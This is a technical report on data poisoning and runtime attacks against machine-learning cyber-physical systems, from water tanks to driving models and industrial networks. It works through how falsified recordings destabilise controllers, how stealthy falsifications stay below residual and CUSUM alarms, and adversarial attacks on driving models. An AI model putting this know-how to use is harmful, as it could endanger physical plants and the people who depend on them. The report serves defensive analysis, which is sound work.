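# Data poisoning and runtime disruption of machine-learning cyber-physical systems on open channels

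## Learned models in physical control and the channels that feed them

In a cyber-physical system, computers measure and control a physical process through sensors and actuators. Examples include waterworks, power grids, insulin pumps and modern cars. Engineers used to write all the control rules by hand, and in much of industry they still do. Some rules now come from machine learning, where a program computes them from recorded data.

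A learned rule depends on data both during training and whenever it runs. These data often cross an *open channel*, meaning any path that someone other than the intended sender can write to, or on which a legitimate participant can lie. An attacker with access to such a channel can commit *data poisoning* by falsifying the data that engineers use to train, retrain or design a model. The attacker can also carry out a *runtime attack* by falsifying, delaying or blocking the data that a finished model receives while it operates. How much damage either attack does depends on the physics of the system being controlled.

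### The control loop

A control loop that keeps a water tank at a set level has four parts. The tank is the *plant*, the physical process being controlled. A gauge (the sensor) measures the level, a controller compares the reading with the set level and computes a command, and a valve (the actuator) carries out the command. This changes the level, and the loop repeats. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the same four parts in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* and says one pass through the loop can take from milliseconds to minutes. "Operational technology" is the industry's name for computers that run physical equipment. A car has the same loop, with cameras as sensors and the steering and brakes as actuators.

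The mathematics is short. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, use the standard form for a plant that a computer samples at regular steps:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the plant at step k, u(k) is the command, A describes how the state changes without a command, and B describes how the command changes it. A simple controller sets u(k) = Kx(k), where the *gain* K is the strength of the response. Substituting this for u(k) in the plant equation gives x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k) for the whole loop.

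For the tank, let x be the water's height above its set level, in centimetres, and u the number of centimetres the valves add or drain in one step. The level stays constant when the valves are shut, so A = 1, and B = 1 because u and x are both in centimetres. With K = −0.5, the controller drains half of any excess at each step, so the factor A + BK is 0.5. An excess of 8 cm becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and the loop is *stable* because the error shrinks toward zero.

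With the same tank, gauge and valve but K = −2.5, the factor is −1.5. The controller drains 20 cm to correct an excess of 8 cm, which leaves the tank 12 cm low. The next correction leaves it 18 cm high, the one after that 27 cm low, and the swings keep growing until the tank overflows or runs dry. When the state is a list of numbers and A, B and K are matrices, the system is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK (the matrix's counterpart of the single factor) has a magnitude below 1.

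### Where the learned models are

A car can have a learned model at nearly every point of the control loop. Perception models turn camera images into lane lines and other road users. State estimation uses noisy readings to infer quantities that no sensor reports directly, such as the speed of the car ahead. Forecasting models predict where that car will be in a few seconds, and a planner uses the forecast. The system may also have a *learned controller*, whose rule for choosing actions came from data. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) adds that the set of models in use can change with what the car is doing, since a curb detector matters in parking and a lane detector on the highway.

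Learned models can also detect attacks, working outside the control loop. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a control system's signals to identify each compromised sensor, controller or actuator in real time.

Industrial operators use learned models more cautiously than carmakers do. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australian and other partner agencies, describes how AI is used at each level of a plant. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks like balancing loads or spotting anomalies. At higher levels, models look for early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and advise operators. The guidance recommends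 limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". So in many plants, an attack on a model would affect the physical process by misleading an operator or suppressing an alarm. This would happen more slowly than in a car and give a person some chance to notice.

### The residual and the alarm

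The usual check on a reading is to compare it with the physics. If the tank stood 8 cm high and the controller drained 4, the gauge should now show about 4. The *residual* is the difference between the measurement and the value that a model of the plant predicts for it:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

with y for the reading and ŷ for the prediction. The simplest alarm, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) sets it out, goes off when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ. A gauge that shows 9 where the model predicts 4 leaves a residual of 5, and with τ = 3 the alarm sounds.

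Choosing the threshold τ is difficult because gauges are noisy, so the residual is rarely zero even without an attack. Suppose the residual follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A threshold of 3 cm then gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of untampered readings, or some 230 a day at one reading a second. Operators will not tolerate that many, so they raise the threshold, which lets larger falsifications go undetected. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the threshold as this trade-off between false alarms and the damage an attack can do.

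Their review lists six ways of turning residuals into an alarm. One of the more sophisticated is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds each new residual to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. With an allowance of 1 and a limit of 5, a steady residual of 2 sets off the alarm at the fifth step, though it would never cross the plain threshold of 3. An attacker who knows the rule can still aim for a *stealthy* attack, which keeps every monitored quantity below its threshold.

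All of these alarms need a trustworthy prediction. If engineers fitted the prediction model to falsified records, the alarm is wrong from the start. Some newer design methods compute the controller directly from data, without an explicit model of the plant. Digge and colleagues point out that the modelling step these methods skip was also a natural place to notice inconsistencies in the data.

### Sorting the attacks

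The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) is the current reference for the general terms. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

For a control system, the first distinction between attacks is the stage at which they occur. The taxonomy puts *poisoning* in the training stage. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training samples. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, for instance by sending bad updates to a model that several sites train together. *Evasion* occurs after deployment, when the attacker alters an input so that the trained model gives a wrong answer, often with a change too small for a person to see. A *backdoor* attack spans both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training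 data and later presents it to the running model.

Designing a controller from recordings counts as training here. Suppose an attacker alters the tank's records so that the valve looks five times weaker than it is. The engineer, working with B = 0.2, picks K = −2.5 and calculates a stable factor of 0.5. On the real tank, where B = 1, the same K gives a factor of −1.5, which is unstable. The attacker never touched the running plant, and Digge and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the poisoning of design data from *false data injection*, the runtime attack that replaces true measurements or messages with chosen false ones.

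Training and running overlap when a model keeps learning in service. A false reading then affects the model's output when it arrives, and may affect it again later as a training example.

The type of attack is separate from its timing. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* gives simple examples of falsification: a constant 2 °C offset on a thermometer, a slow drift in a flow reading, and a valve held in one position. *Dual State-space Fidelity Blade (D-STAB)* (2025) describes a replay attack as resending valid but outdated data. For example, the attacker could record the tank's readings during a quiet hour and replay them while the water rises. Delaying or blocking messages does not change their content. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) discusses a selective version in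 which the attacker suppresses chosen messages, exploiting the control loop's need for timely data.

The NIST taxonomy covers only part of this second list. Two of its three attacker goals, breaking a system's availability and breaking the integrity of its output, apply to a tank or a car (the third is stealing private information). But it leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity, so it excludes jamming the gauge's radio link, even though the learned controller goes just as wrong. NIST's operational technology guide covers blocked and delayed information, but AI is not a major subject in its 2023 edition. NIST has proposed adding guidance on AI and machine learning in a revision, and took comments on the plan until 23 February 2026. For now, anyone assessing a learned controller needs the terms from both documents.

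An outside attacker has access to the channel but no credentials. Message signing, which adds a cryptographic code showing who sent a message and that nobody altered it, blocks most forgeries by outsiders but cannot stop jamming. An insider has valid credentials, so their false messages pass authentication. The insider may be a disgruntled employee or an ordinary member of the network, such as a car that is authorized to report what its sensors detect but reports something else.

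Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST's taxonomy ranges from white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the model, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, with little or no knowledge. Control theorists tend to assume that the attacker fully knows the plant, the controller and the alarm threshold. Anand and colleagues use this assumption as a worst-case benchmark but acknowledge that real attackers may know much less. Open channels make the assumption more plausible because attackers can learn from the traffic. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* describes attackers who work out a plant's dynamics by listening to the traffic between controller and process. Listening alone is hard to detect but can take a long time, especially if the plant is in a steady state and the traffic reveals little about its dynamics. Injecting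 test commands speeds up the learning but makes the attacker easier to detect.

### Why delay and loss do more harm here

The NIST guide contrasts physical control with ordinary computing, which can often accept long or irregular delays and can fix a fault by rebooting. In physical control, such delays are unacceptable and even momentary downtime may be, so operators plan outages days or weeks ahead.

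The tank shows why. A controller with K = −1 drains the whole excess in one step, so if an inflow raises the water by 8 cm, the controller drains 8 cm and the tank is level again. If every reading arrives one step late, the excess runs 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and keeps repeating, because each correction is based on a reading that was accurate when taken but is now out of date. With readings two steps late, the swings grow. The gentler controller with K = −0.5 remains stable with a delay of two steps but not three, so how much delay is dangerous depends on how strongly the controller corrects.

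Blocking messages is a cruder attack. Suppose the valve holds its last command whenever messages stop. If the attacker cuts the link just after the controller has ordered 4 cm drained per step, the level falls from 8 cm to 4 cm to 0 and keeps falling.

This sensitivity also limits the defences. Anand and colleagues warn that cryptographic protection can destabilise a loop by adding delay, and the NIST guide notes that many field devices lack the computing power for modern security features. A learned model adds computing time too, and CISA cautions that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of industrial control. NIST's taxonomy includes *energy-latency attacks*, which exploit the energy and time a model uses to run. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested similar attacks on two driving models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, which produce a chain of reasoning along with a path for the car. Attempts to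 slow the models down succeeded at modest rates, and none of the attacks tested shut the reasoning down altogether.

### Feedback, and what a test score leaves out

In the earlier example of the stable tank, with its factor of 0.5, if the gauge reads 8 cm too high just once, the controller drains 4 cm it should have kept. The next reading is correct and shows the tank 4 cm low, and feedback then reduces the shortfall to 2 cm, then 1 cm.

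If the gauge always reads 8 cm too high, the controller drains the tank until the reading matches the target, and the actual level stays 8 cm too low. In the loop with the factor of −1.5, a single false reading is enough to start a swing that grows as the controller responds to the correct readings that follow. False readings from one gauge can therefore cause a brief dip, a permanent shortfall or an overflow.

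As a real machine moves, it can switch from damping errors to amplifying them. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) studied robots that carry out a short run of planned actions before observing again, and found that whether a small error in an action grew or faded depended on the robot's state. A predictor using the camera and joint readings could partly predict which would happen, scoring between 0.63 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was much worse at predicting how far an error would grow. The timing of a false input may therefore matter as much as its size.

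A policy that copies human drivers is trained mostly on the situations those drivers get into, and *LaWanle* (2026) describes how its errors compound outside them. An attacker needs only to cause a small disturbance that takes the car into an unfamiliar situation, where the model performs worse and the car drifts even further from the situations it was trained on.

Tests on recorded data miss all of this. Developers normally score a driving model *open-loop*: they show it recorded scenes and measure how far its planned path lies from the human driver's, so its mistakes never change what it is shown next. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores of both kinds. Across seven methods, the rank correlation between path error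 and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, with a p-value of 0.43. A useful error measure would give a correlation close to −1, since less error should mean better driving. Seven methods are too few to rule out a real link, but the individual results show that a smaller path error does not guarantee better driving. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73, and the second-worst driving score, 37.72, while Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the best score, 65.89.

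A better open-loop test exists. Wang and colleagues scored planned paths for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight methods. But the planner that scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road came fifth of the eight in closed-loop driving, because the simulator penalises cars that go too slowly. They suggest that open-loop scores may still miss a "snowball effect", in which small deviations compound into failures. Nobody was attacking these planners, so the comparison applies to attacks only by analogy.

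Direct evidence on the effects of attacks is mixed. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three leading attacks that hide objects such as stop signs and pedestrians from a car's detector. Across four popular detectors, the attacks often did not make the car as a whole do anything dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the finding that attacks that fool the detector more than 70% of the time can still have no effect on the full system, once tracking, planning and control are in place. This offers little reassurance, because the 2023 study also proposed an attack that accounts for the rest of the car in order to overcome this limitation.

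Other attacks remain effective in closed-loop tests. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some of the camera frames significantly degraded driving in closed-loop simulation. *ReasonBreak* reports that attempts to alter the planned path succeeded in 72% of closed-loop trials on Alpamayo1 and 48% on Alpamayo1.5. Such figures are still scarce because, according to *AD²*, research on attacks against autonomous driving rarely uses closed-loop tests.

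## Industrial networks that accept unsigned messages

Many industrial networks carry readings and commands using protocols (rules for exchanging messages) designed decades ago for reliability and uptime. The original versions of two common protocols, Modbus and DNP3, and of S7, which Siemens uses for its controllers, give devices no way to verify who sent a message. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most operational technology networks run without authentication or encryption.

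### What an attacker can do with unsigned messages

A control-room computer can read the level of a water tank by sending a Modbus request to the tank's controller, which returns a number. A Modbus request contains little more than a device address, a code for "read" or "write", a location in the device's memory and, for a write, the new value. It has no field for proving who sent it. Some protocols add a checksum, which detects accidental damage in transmission but not tampering, because anyone who alters a message can compute a new checksum to match.

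An attacker who reaches this network can send the valve a command as if it came from the control room, or answer in place of the gauge. An attacker between two devices can change a reading of 8 cm to 0 in transit, and the controller will leave the valves shut while the level in the tank is too high.

If a running model receives the forged reading, the attack is false data injection. The plant's historian, the database where operators archive measurements, may also store the reading. Engineers who later train a model on that archive have no signature to distinguish the forged reading from the true ones, so the same forgery can also poison the training data.

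Attack detectors that learn from network traffic have the same weakness. CISA's guide calls statistical models of normal behaviour "highly effective" in industrial networks, where little changes from day to day, but it advises operators to choose a learning period that covers every mode of operation. If an attacker is already active during that period, the detector may learn to treat the attacker's traffic as normal. The guide also describes detectors that need no training data because they use limits written by engineers.

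For networks without secure communication, CISA suggests monitoring the timing of messages. If a gauge that normally reports once a second appears to report twice a second, someone may be impersonating it. This check can miss an attacker who alters messages in transit, since the number of messages stays the same.

### Signing and encryption

To sign a reading, the sending device runs the message and a secret key through a cryptographic function and attaches the resulting code. The receiver checks the code with the same key or the matching public key. If someone changes a reading from 8 to 0 in transit, the code no longer matches, and an attacker without the secret key cannot compute a new one. An attacker can still record a signed message and resend it with its valid code, so a secure protocol must also sign a counter or timestamp to stop these replay attacks.

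Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Everyone on the network can see a signed but unencrypted reading of 8 cm, but nobody can alter it unnoticed. Encryption often includes signing, but CISA warns that operators need to verify that their systems enforce the integrity check, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*.

For physical control, CISA prioritizes signing over encryption because a forged command can move a valve, while an eavesdropper only learns the level in a tank. Encryption also makes traffic harder for defenders to inspect. Where encryption is needed, CISA's guide suggests encrypting the parts of a message that reveal its purpose, such as memory addresses and function codes, and describes frequent updates of process values as often less sensitive. That advice is less convincing where an attacker wants to work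 out a plant's dynamics by listening, because such an attacker needs the stream of values and commands.

### Why operators have not adopted secure protocols

Secure versions of the main protocols have existed for more than twenty years, but few operators use them. CISA's *Barriers to Secure OT Communication* (February 2026) examines why, drawing on interviews with owners and operators of industrial systems in the water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture sectors. WaterISAC's summary, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), identifies cost, complexity and operational risk as the main barriers.

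Operators told CISA that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. Some vendors also charge a licence fee, and operators have to pay for staff training and for hardware that can handle the cryptography. They saw *segmentation* (dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them) and continuous monitoring as more predictable and easier to justify.

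Relying on segmentation is risky because attackers do cross the boundaries. GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) notes that the study cites Chinese state-sponsored groups that have repeatedly reached field networks their owners believed were separate. Buying secure equipment also has risks. One operator in the study had to remove an entire system after the vendor of its proprietary technology went out of business.

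Managing keys is another obstacle. Many secure protocols rely on *certificates*, digital documents that tie a device's identity to its public key and expire on a set date. Someone has to issue, install and renew a certificate for each device. Most of the operators interviewed found this difficult and needed outside help. Responsibility is often unclear, because operations staff look after the field devices and the security team the certificates.

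Operators particularly feared that a device would drop a critical safety message because someone had forgotten to renew a certificate. CISA therefore recommends enforcing signatures gradually. In the first phase, devices sign their messages, but receivers still accept messages that fail the check. Operators tighten the rules later, as they gain confidence.

During that first phase, a forged command still moves the valve, so a failed signature check can only raise an alarm. But if the data historian recorded which readings failed the check, engineers could already exclude them from training data.

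The third concern was availability. Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, and worried that they would be unable to troubleshoot their own networks. They also worried about delay. IEC 61850, an international standard for electrical substation communication, allows at most 3 milliseconds from end to end for certain protection messages, such as those that tell a circuit breaker to open after a fault. If an old device took 1 millisecond to sign a message and the receiver took another to verify the signature, only 1 millisecond would remain for everything else.

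The limit is a serious problem for those messages on slow devices, but it is a poor reason to leave other traffic unsigned. For a tank level reported once a second, the same 2 milliseconds would be 0.2% of the time between readings. CISA asks manufacturers to publish performance data, which would let an operator check whether a device can meet its deadline.

### Replacing equipment or wrapping its traffic

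An operator can replace old devices with ones that sign their own messages, or keep them and add a *gateway*, a separate device that wraps the old traffic in a protected connection. Replacement protects more of the message's path but costs more, and some equipment is very hard to change. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure, in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), cites hardware limits, vendor restrictions and safety certifications that a retrofit could disturb. Newer equipment may not be using its protection either because, according to CISA's guide, operators often disable secure features to simplify integration or keep old devices working.

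With gateways, a reading from the tank takes this path:

gauge → controller → first gateway → long-distance link → second gateway → control room

The gateways protect only the link between them. Messages are unprotected between the gauge and the first gateway, and between the second gateway and the control room. If an attacker on the tank's local network changes a reading from 8 cm to 0 before it reaches the first gateway, that gateway protects the false value as it would a true one. The second gateway confirms that the value hasn't changed since it left the first, and a model in the control room receives the false reading.

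Replacing the controller with one that signs its messages would close most of this gap, but possibly not all of it. Many industrial gauges report the level as the strength of an electric current, which cannot be signed, so protection can start only at the controller.

Gateways still make sense where the long-distance link is the most exposed part of the path, and CISA recommends them when a secure protocol is unavailable. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of the identity company Ping Identity suggests running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first to avoid disrupting operations.

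"Zero trust" means trusting no device or user merely for being inside the network, and assuming a breach has already happened. In its April 2026 guide, CISA rejects applying it to industrial systems in the same way as to office networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 8 October with its own guidance, mainly for defence and national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports the same difficulty in those systems: old and specialised equipment may not support the controls that office systems use. The NSA's announcement set no deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency also warned that adding AI to industrial systems creates new places to attack.

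### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather in Poland, an attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, describes the attacks as purely destructive.

At every wind and solar farm, a device that served as both firewall and remote-access point was open to the internet and accepted a password without a second factor. Once inside, the attacker used default passwords to log in to equipment at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. The attacker replaced the firmware (built-in software) on many of the controllers there with a corrupted version that made them restart endlessly. Some of these controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, but nobody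 had switched the check on, and a flaw in that version of the feature would have let an attacker bypass it.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that even losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. At the large heat and power plant, the attacker had spent months inside the company's network before trying to erase its computers. Security software stopped the erasure after it had begun on more than 100 machines.

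The attack had a more direct physical effect on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attacker's route from a wind farm's cellular router into a private mobile network run by the grid operator. Any device on that network could contact any other, which let the attacker find a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The attacker then used the controller to enter the plant's own network.

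After a week of exploration, the attacker connected to three Siemens controllers over the S7 protocol. Plant staff reported that the controllers had been put into stop mode and locked with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Operators restored the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Contractors were working on site that day, so staff at first thought an engineer had caused the stoppage by mistake.

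Signing the readings and commands would not have prevented most of this, since the attacker mainly logged in to devices and damaged them. At the smaller plant, the commands came from a hijacked but legitimate controller, which could have signed them with its own valid key. For signing to help, the Siemens controllers would also have had to accept stop commands only from a short list of other devices.

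Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska points to the group Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a different Russian state-sponsored group.

CERT Polska describes attacks on controllers, protective relays, network equipment and ordinary computers, but none on a learned model. The only sign of AI was in the program the attacker used to erase files at the manufacturer. The investigators think a language model probably wrote part of it.

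### AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers

In August 2026 the NSA, CISA and three other US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers looking for controllers that are reachable from the internet or poorly separated from other networks, then getting in through default or weak logins. The agencies warn that known flaws also leave exposed controllers open to attack. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program.

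The agencies believe the attackers are mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption. According to the advisory, AI has greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial equipment. It recommends mostly familiar defences, such as taking controllers off the internet, installing updates and restricting who can log in. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, similarly argued in Infosecurity Magazine that closing the attacker's path to critical systems matters more than better AI detection.

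Here too, the attacker used AI as a tool against conventional controllers. Neither the Polish attacks nor the activity in this advisory exploited a learned model. However, an attacker who can change the values stored in a controller can also change the inputs of any model that reads them, and an attacker with read-only access can collect data on how the plant behaves.

### False data that signing cannot stop

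A valid signature does not show that a message is true. If an attacker takes over a sensor or the controller that reports for it, the device will sign false readings with its own key. The Polish attacker had enough access to replace firmware on many substation controllers and used that access to disable them. With more effort, someone with the same access might have installed firmware that kept running and reported false values.

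An insider's false messages also pass the check. CISA's guide recommends limiting which users and devices can read or change each value in a controller. These limits can keep a pump technician from altering the tank's level readings, but the person responsible for those readings could still falsify them.

An attacker can also falsify the physical signal without touching the network. Suppose the tank's gauge hangs above the water and measures the level by timing an echo from the surface. If someone holds a board under the gauge, 8 cm above the water, the echo returns early and the gauge reports a level 8 cm too high. The gauge has correctly measured the distance to the nearest surface, which is now the board. Its controller signs the reading, the control room verifies the signature, and the tank drains until the water is 8 cm too low.

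The physics of the tank may still reveal the attack. If the board appears all at once, the reading jumps by 8 cm and sets off the alarm, which has a threshold of 3 cm. But if the gap between board and water grows by only 1 cm per step, the residual is 1 cm each time, too small to set off the alarm. The cumulative sum also stays at zero, because its allowance is 1. A second gauge of a different kind, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank, would show the true level.

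## A controller designed from falsified recordings

In *data-driven control*, engineers compute a controller directly from a recording of how the plant responded to test commands. In the older approach, they first fit a model to the recording and then design a controller for the model. Skipping the model saves work on plants that are hard to describe mathematically, but the designer then relies entirely on the recording. If an attacker has altered it, the controller can make the real loop unstable, as happened with the tank's falsified records.

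### Computing a controller without a model

Suppose a chemical reactor's temperature drifts away from its set point. At step k, the deviation is x(k) degrees, and heating or cooling changes it by u(k) degrees. Without heating or cooling, the deviation grows by 20% per step, so x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). The engineer does not know the factor 1.2 and runs two short trials.

| Trial | Starting deviation | Command | True result | Falsified result |
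|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 10 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| Heating | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column is not needed yet. Because the plant is linear, the engineer can scale and add trials to predict new ones. Subtracting 0.7 times the heating trial from the drift trial gives a trial that starts at 10, receives a command of −7 and ends at 12 − 7 = 5. The rule u = −0.7x therefore halves any deviation, and the engineer found it without estimating the 1.2.

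With many states and commands, the method is the same but uses matrices. The engineer puts the starting states in a matrix X₋, the commands in U and the resulting states in X₊, with one column per step. A solver then looks for a matrix of weights G such that X₋G = I (the identity matrix) and the closed loop, X₊G, is stable. The controller's gain is K = UG.

This works only if the recording is varied enough. If the engineer had always cooled by the starting deviation, every trial would be a scaled copy of "start at 10, command −10, result 2", and the engineer could not separate the drift from the effect of the cooling. Control theorists avoid this by requiring *persistent excitation*. They write the command sequence in rows, each shifted by one step from the row above, and call the sequence persistently exciting of order L if L such rows are linearly independent (with several commands, each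 row becomes a block of rows). For a controllable plant with n states, order n + 1 guarantees that a noise-free recording determines A and B. With m commands, this order requires at least (m + 1)(n + 1) − 1 steps, or at least 14 for a plant with four states and two commands.

### Shifting the apparent plant

Digge and colleagues proved in April 2026 that an attacker can falsify such a recording so that every controller the engineers might reasonably choose will fail. The attacker adds a fixed multiple d of each starting state to the state that followed it:

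falsified X₊ = X₊ + dX₋

The recording now fits a plant with A + dI in place of A, while B is unchanged. With d = 2, the drift trial's result changes from 12 to 32 (last column of the table), so the reactor's true factor of 1.2 appears as 3.2. The heating trial's result stays at 10 because that trial started from zero.

An engineer who wants to halve the deviation now picks u = −2.7x because, according to the falsified recordings, this turns a deviation of 10 into 32 − 27 = 5. On the real reactor, the same command turns it into 12 − 27 = −15. Each step multiplies the deviation by −1.5, so the next two deviations are 22.5 and about −34.

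A more cautious choice of gain would not have helped, because no value of K stabilises both the apparent reactor and the real one. The apparent reactor requires K between −4.2 and −2.2, and the real one requires K between −2.2 and −0.2.

The general proof uses eigenvalues. If λ is an eigenvalue of the true closed loop A + BK, with eigenvector v, then

(A + BK + dI)v = (λ + d)v

so the apparent closed loop has the eigenvalue λ + d. The engineers have made the apparent loop stable, which means |λ + d| < 1. By the triangle inequality, |λ| ≥ |d| − |λ + d|, and with |d| at least 2 this is greater than 2 − 1 = 1. Every eigenvalue of the true loop therefore lies outside the stable region, although a single one would have been enough to make it unstable.

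The attacker needs to know only that the engineers will stabilise the plant they see in the recording, not A, B or the design method. Digge and colleagues also proved the converse, that when |d| is below 2, some gain stabilises both the apparent and the true plant. The attack is then no longer guaranteed to work, but it can still cause harm. An engineer who always aims for an apparent factor of 0.5 gets a true factor of 0.5 − d, so d = 1.5 is enough to cause swings that never die out.

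### Making the false readings fit together

The attack as described suits a table of separate trials. In a continuous run, each reading is both the result of one step and the start of the next. If the attacker changes a reading only where it appears as a result, the data contain two different temperatures for the same moment.

Digge and colleagues therefore give a second construction that produces a single consistent sequence. The attacker leaves the first reading alone. At each later step, the attacker works out how the plant would have carried forward the falsification so far, and adds d times the current false reading. The attacker can calculate the plant's response without knowing A by combining recorded steps, as the engineers do. The starting states in the combination must add up to the current falsification, and the commands must cancel to zero. The same combination of results then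 gives what the plant would have done with the falsification.

Suppose the reactor starts 10 degrees too hot and the engineer gives the commands 5, −5 and −5. The true deviations are 10, 17, 15.4 and 13.5. With d = 2, the false record shows 10, 37, 113 and 358, which anyone present that day would question. With d = −2, it shows 10, −3, −2.6 and −2.9, which looks harmless. But the apparent factor is then −0.8, and any gain that stabilises a plant with that factor leaves the true factor between 1 and 3.

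Digge and colleagues simulated a standard model of a batch reactor with four states and two commands. They recorded 15 steps with random commands and applied d = −2. The design program found a gain that stabilised the apparent reactor, without any sign of trouble, but with that gain the true reactor's state grew exponentially. The consistent version of the attack had the same outcome, though its false readings grew exponentially and were far from the true ones after a few steps. The attack still destabilised the reactor when they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the recording. With more noise, the attacker needed a larger d to push every eigenvalue out of the stable region.

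This evidence covers linear plants whose full state the engineers can measure. The trajectory version also requires the attacker to have the complete recording before changing it, so it suits an intruder in a data archive better than one who alters readings in transit.

### Small changes computed by gradient

Russo and Proutiere (2021) believed their paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, to be the first analysis of data poisoning against this kind of design. Their attacker can change the data by only a limited amount and wants to do as much harm as possible. Finding the most harmful change is a two-level optimisation problem, because each trial change requires working out which controller the engineers would then compute. They derived how the controller's parameters respond to each data point and used this gradient to improve the attack step by step. The method finds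 a local optimum, which may not be the most harmful attack possible.

They tested it on a simulated flexible transmission, a benchmark for digital control, with 512 data points per recording. The design method was virtual reference feedback tuning, which adjusts a controller until the closed loop resembles a model of the behaviour the engineer wants. When the engineers used random, persistently exciting commands, the attack made these shares of 512 simulated loops unstable:

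| Change to recorded commands | Outputs changed by 1% | Outputs changed by 3.7% | Outputs changed by 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

The percentages in the headings are upper limits on the total size of the change relative to the clean signal. Random noise of similar size barely affected the controller's performance, so the harm came from the careful choice of changes.

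Better test commands did not make the design safer, although in theory more exciting data forces the attacker to make larger changes to move the controller's parameters. When Russo and Proutiere replaced the random commands with a single pulse, the highest share of unstable loops was 47.1%, and it fell below 2% at the largest output budget. This may be partly because their attacker was maximising the designer's error measure, and instability was only a side effect.

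Russo and Proutiere concluded that engineers should strictly check the integrity of the recorded commands, because attacks that left the commands alone almost never destabilised the loop. Digge and colleagues' attack changes only the recorded states and still destabilises the plant every time, though it needs much larger changes. The states therefore need protection too. Checking the commands is still worthwhile and easy, because engineers usually choose the test commands themselves and can keep a copy to compare with the archive.

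### When the recording passes every test

The size of a falsification does not determine how easy it is to detect. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) gives an example with the plant x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + 0.5u(k) plus noise. The attacker replaces the recorded commands with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. The new commands pass any test of the commands alone, because they are statistically identical to the originals. But they are unrelated to the recorded states, so the estimated effect of a command shrinks toward zero as the recording gets longer.

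A test of whether the commands influence the states does catch this. Russo used an F-statistic, which is large when they clearly do. With 1,000 samples, it was about 233 on clean data and 0.15 on falsified data. Russo then designed a different attack that gets past classical tests of this kind, including tests of the residuals and their correlations.

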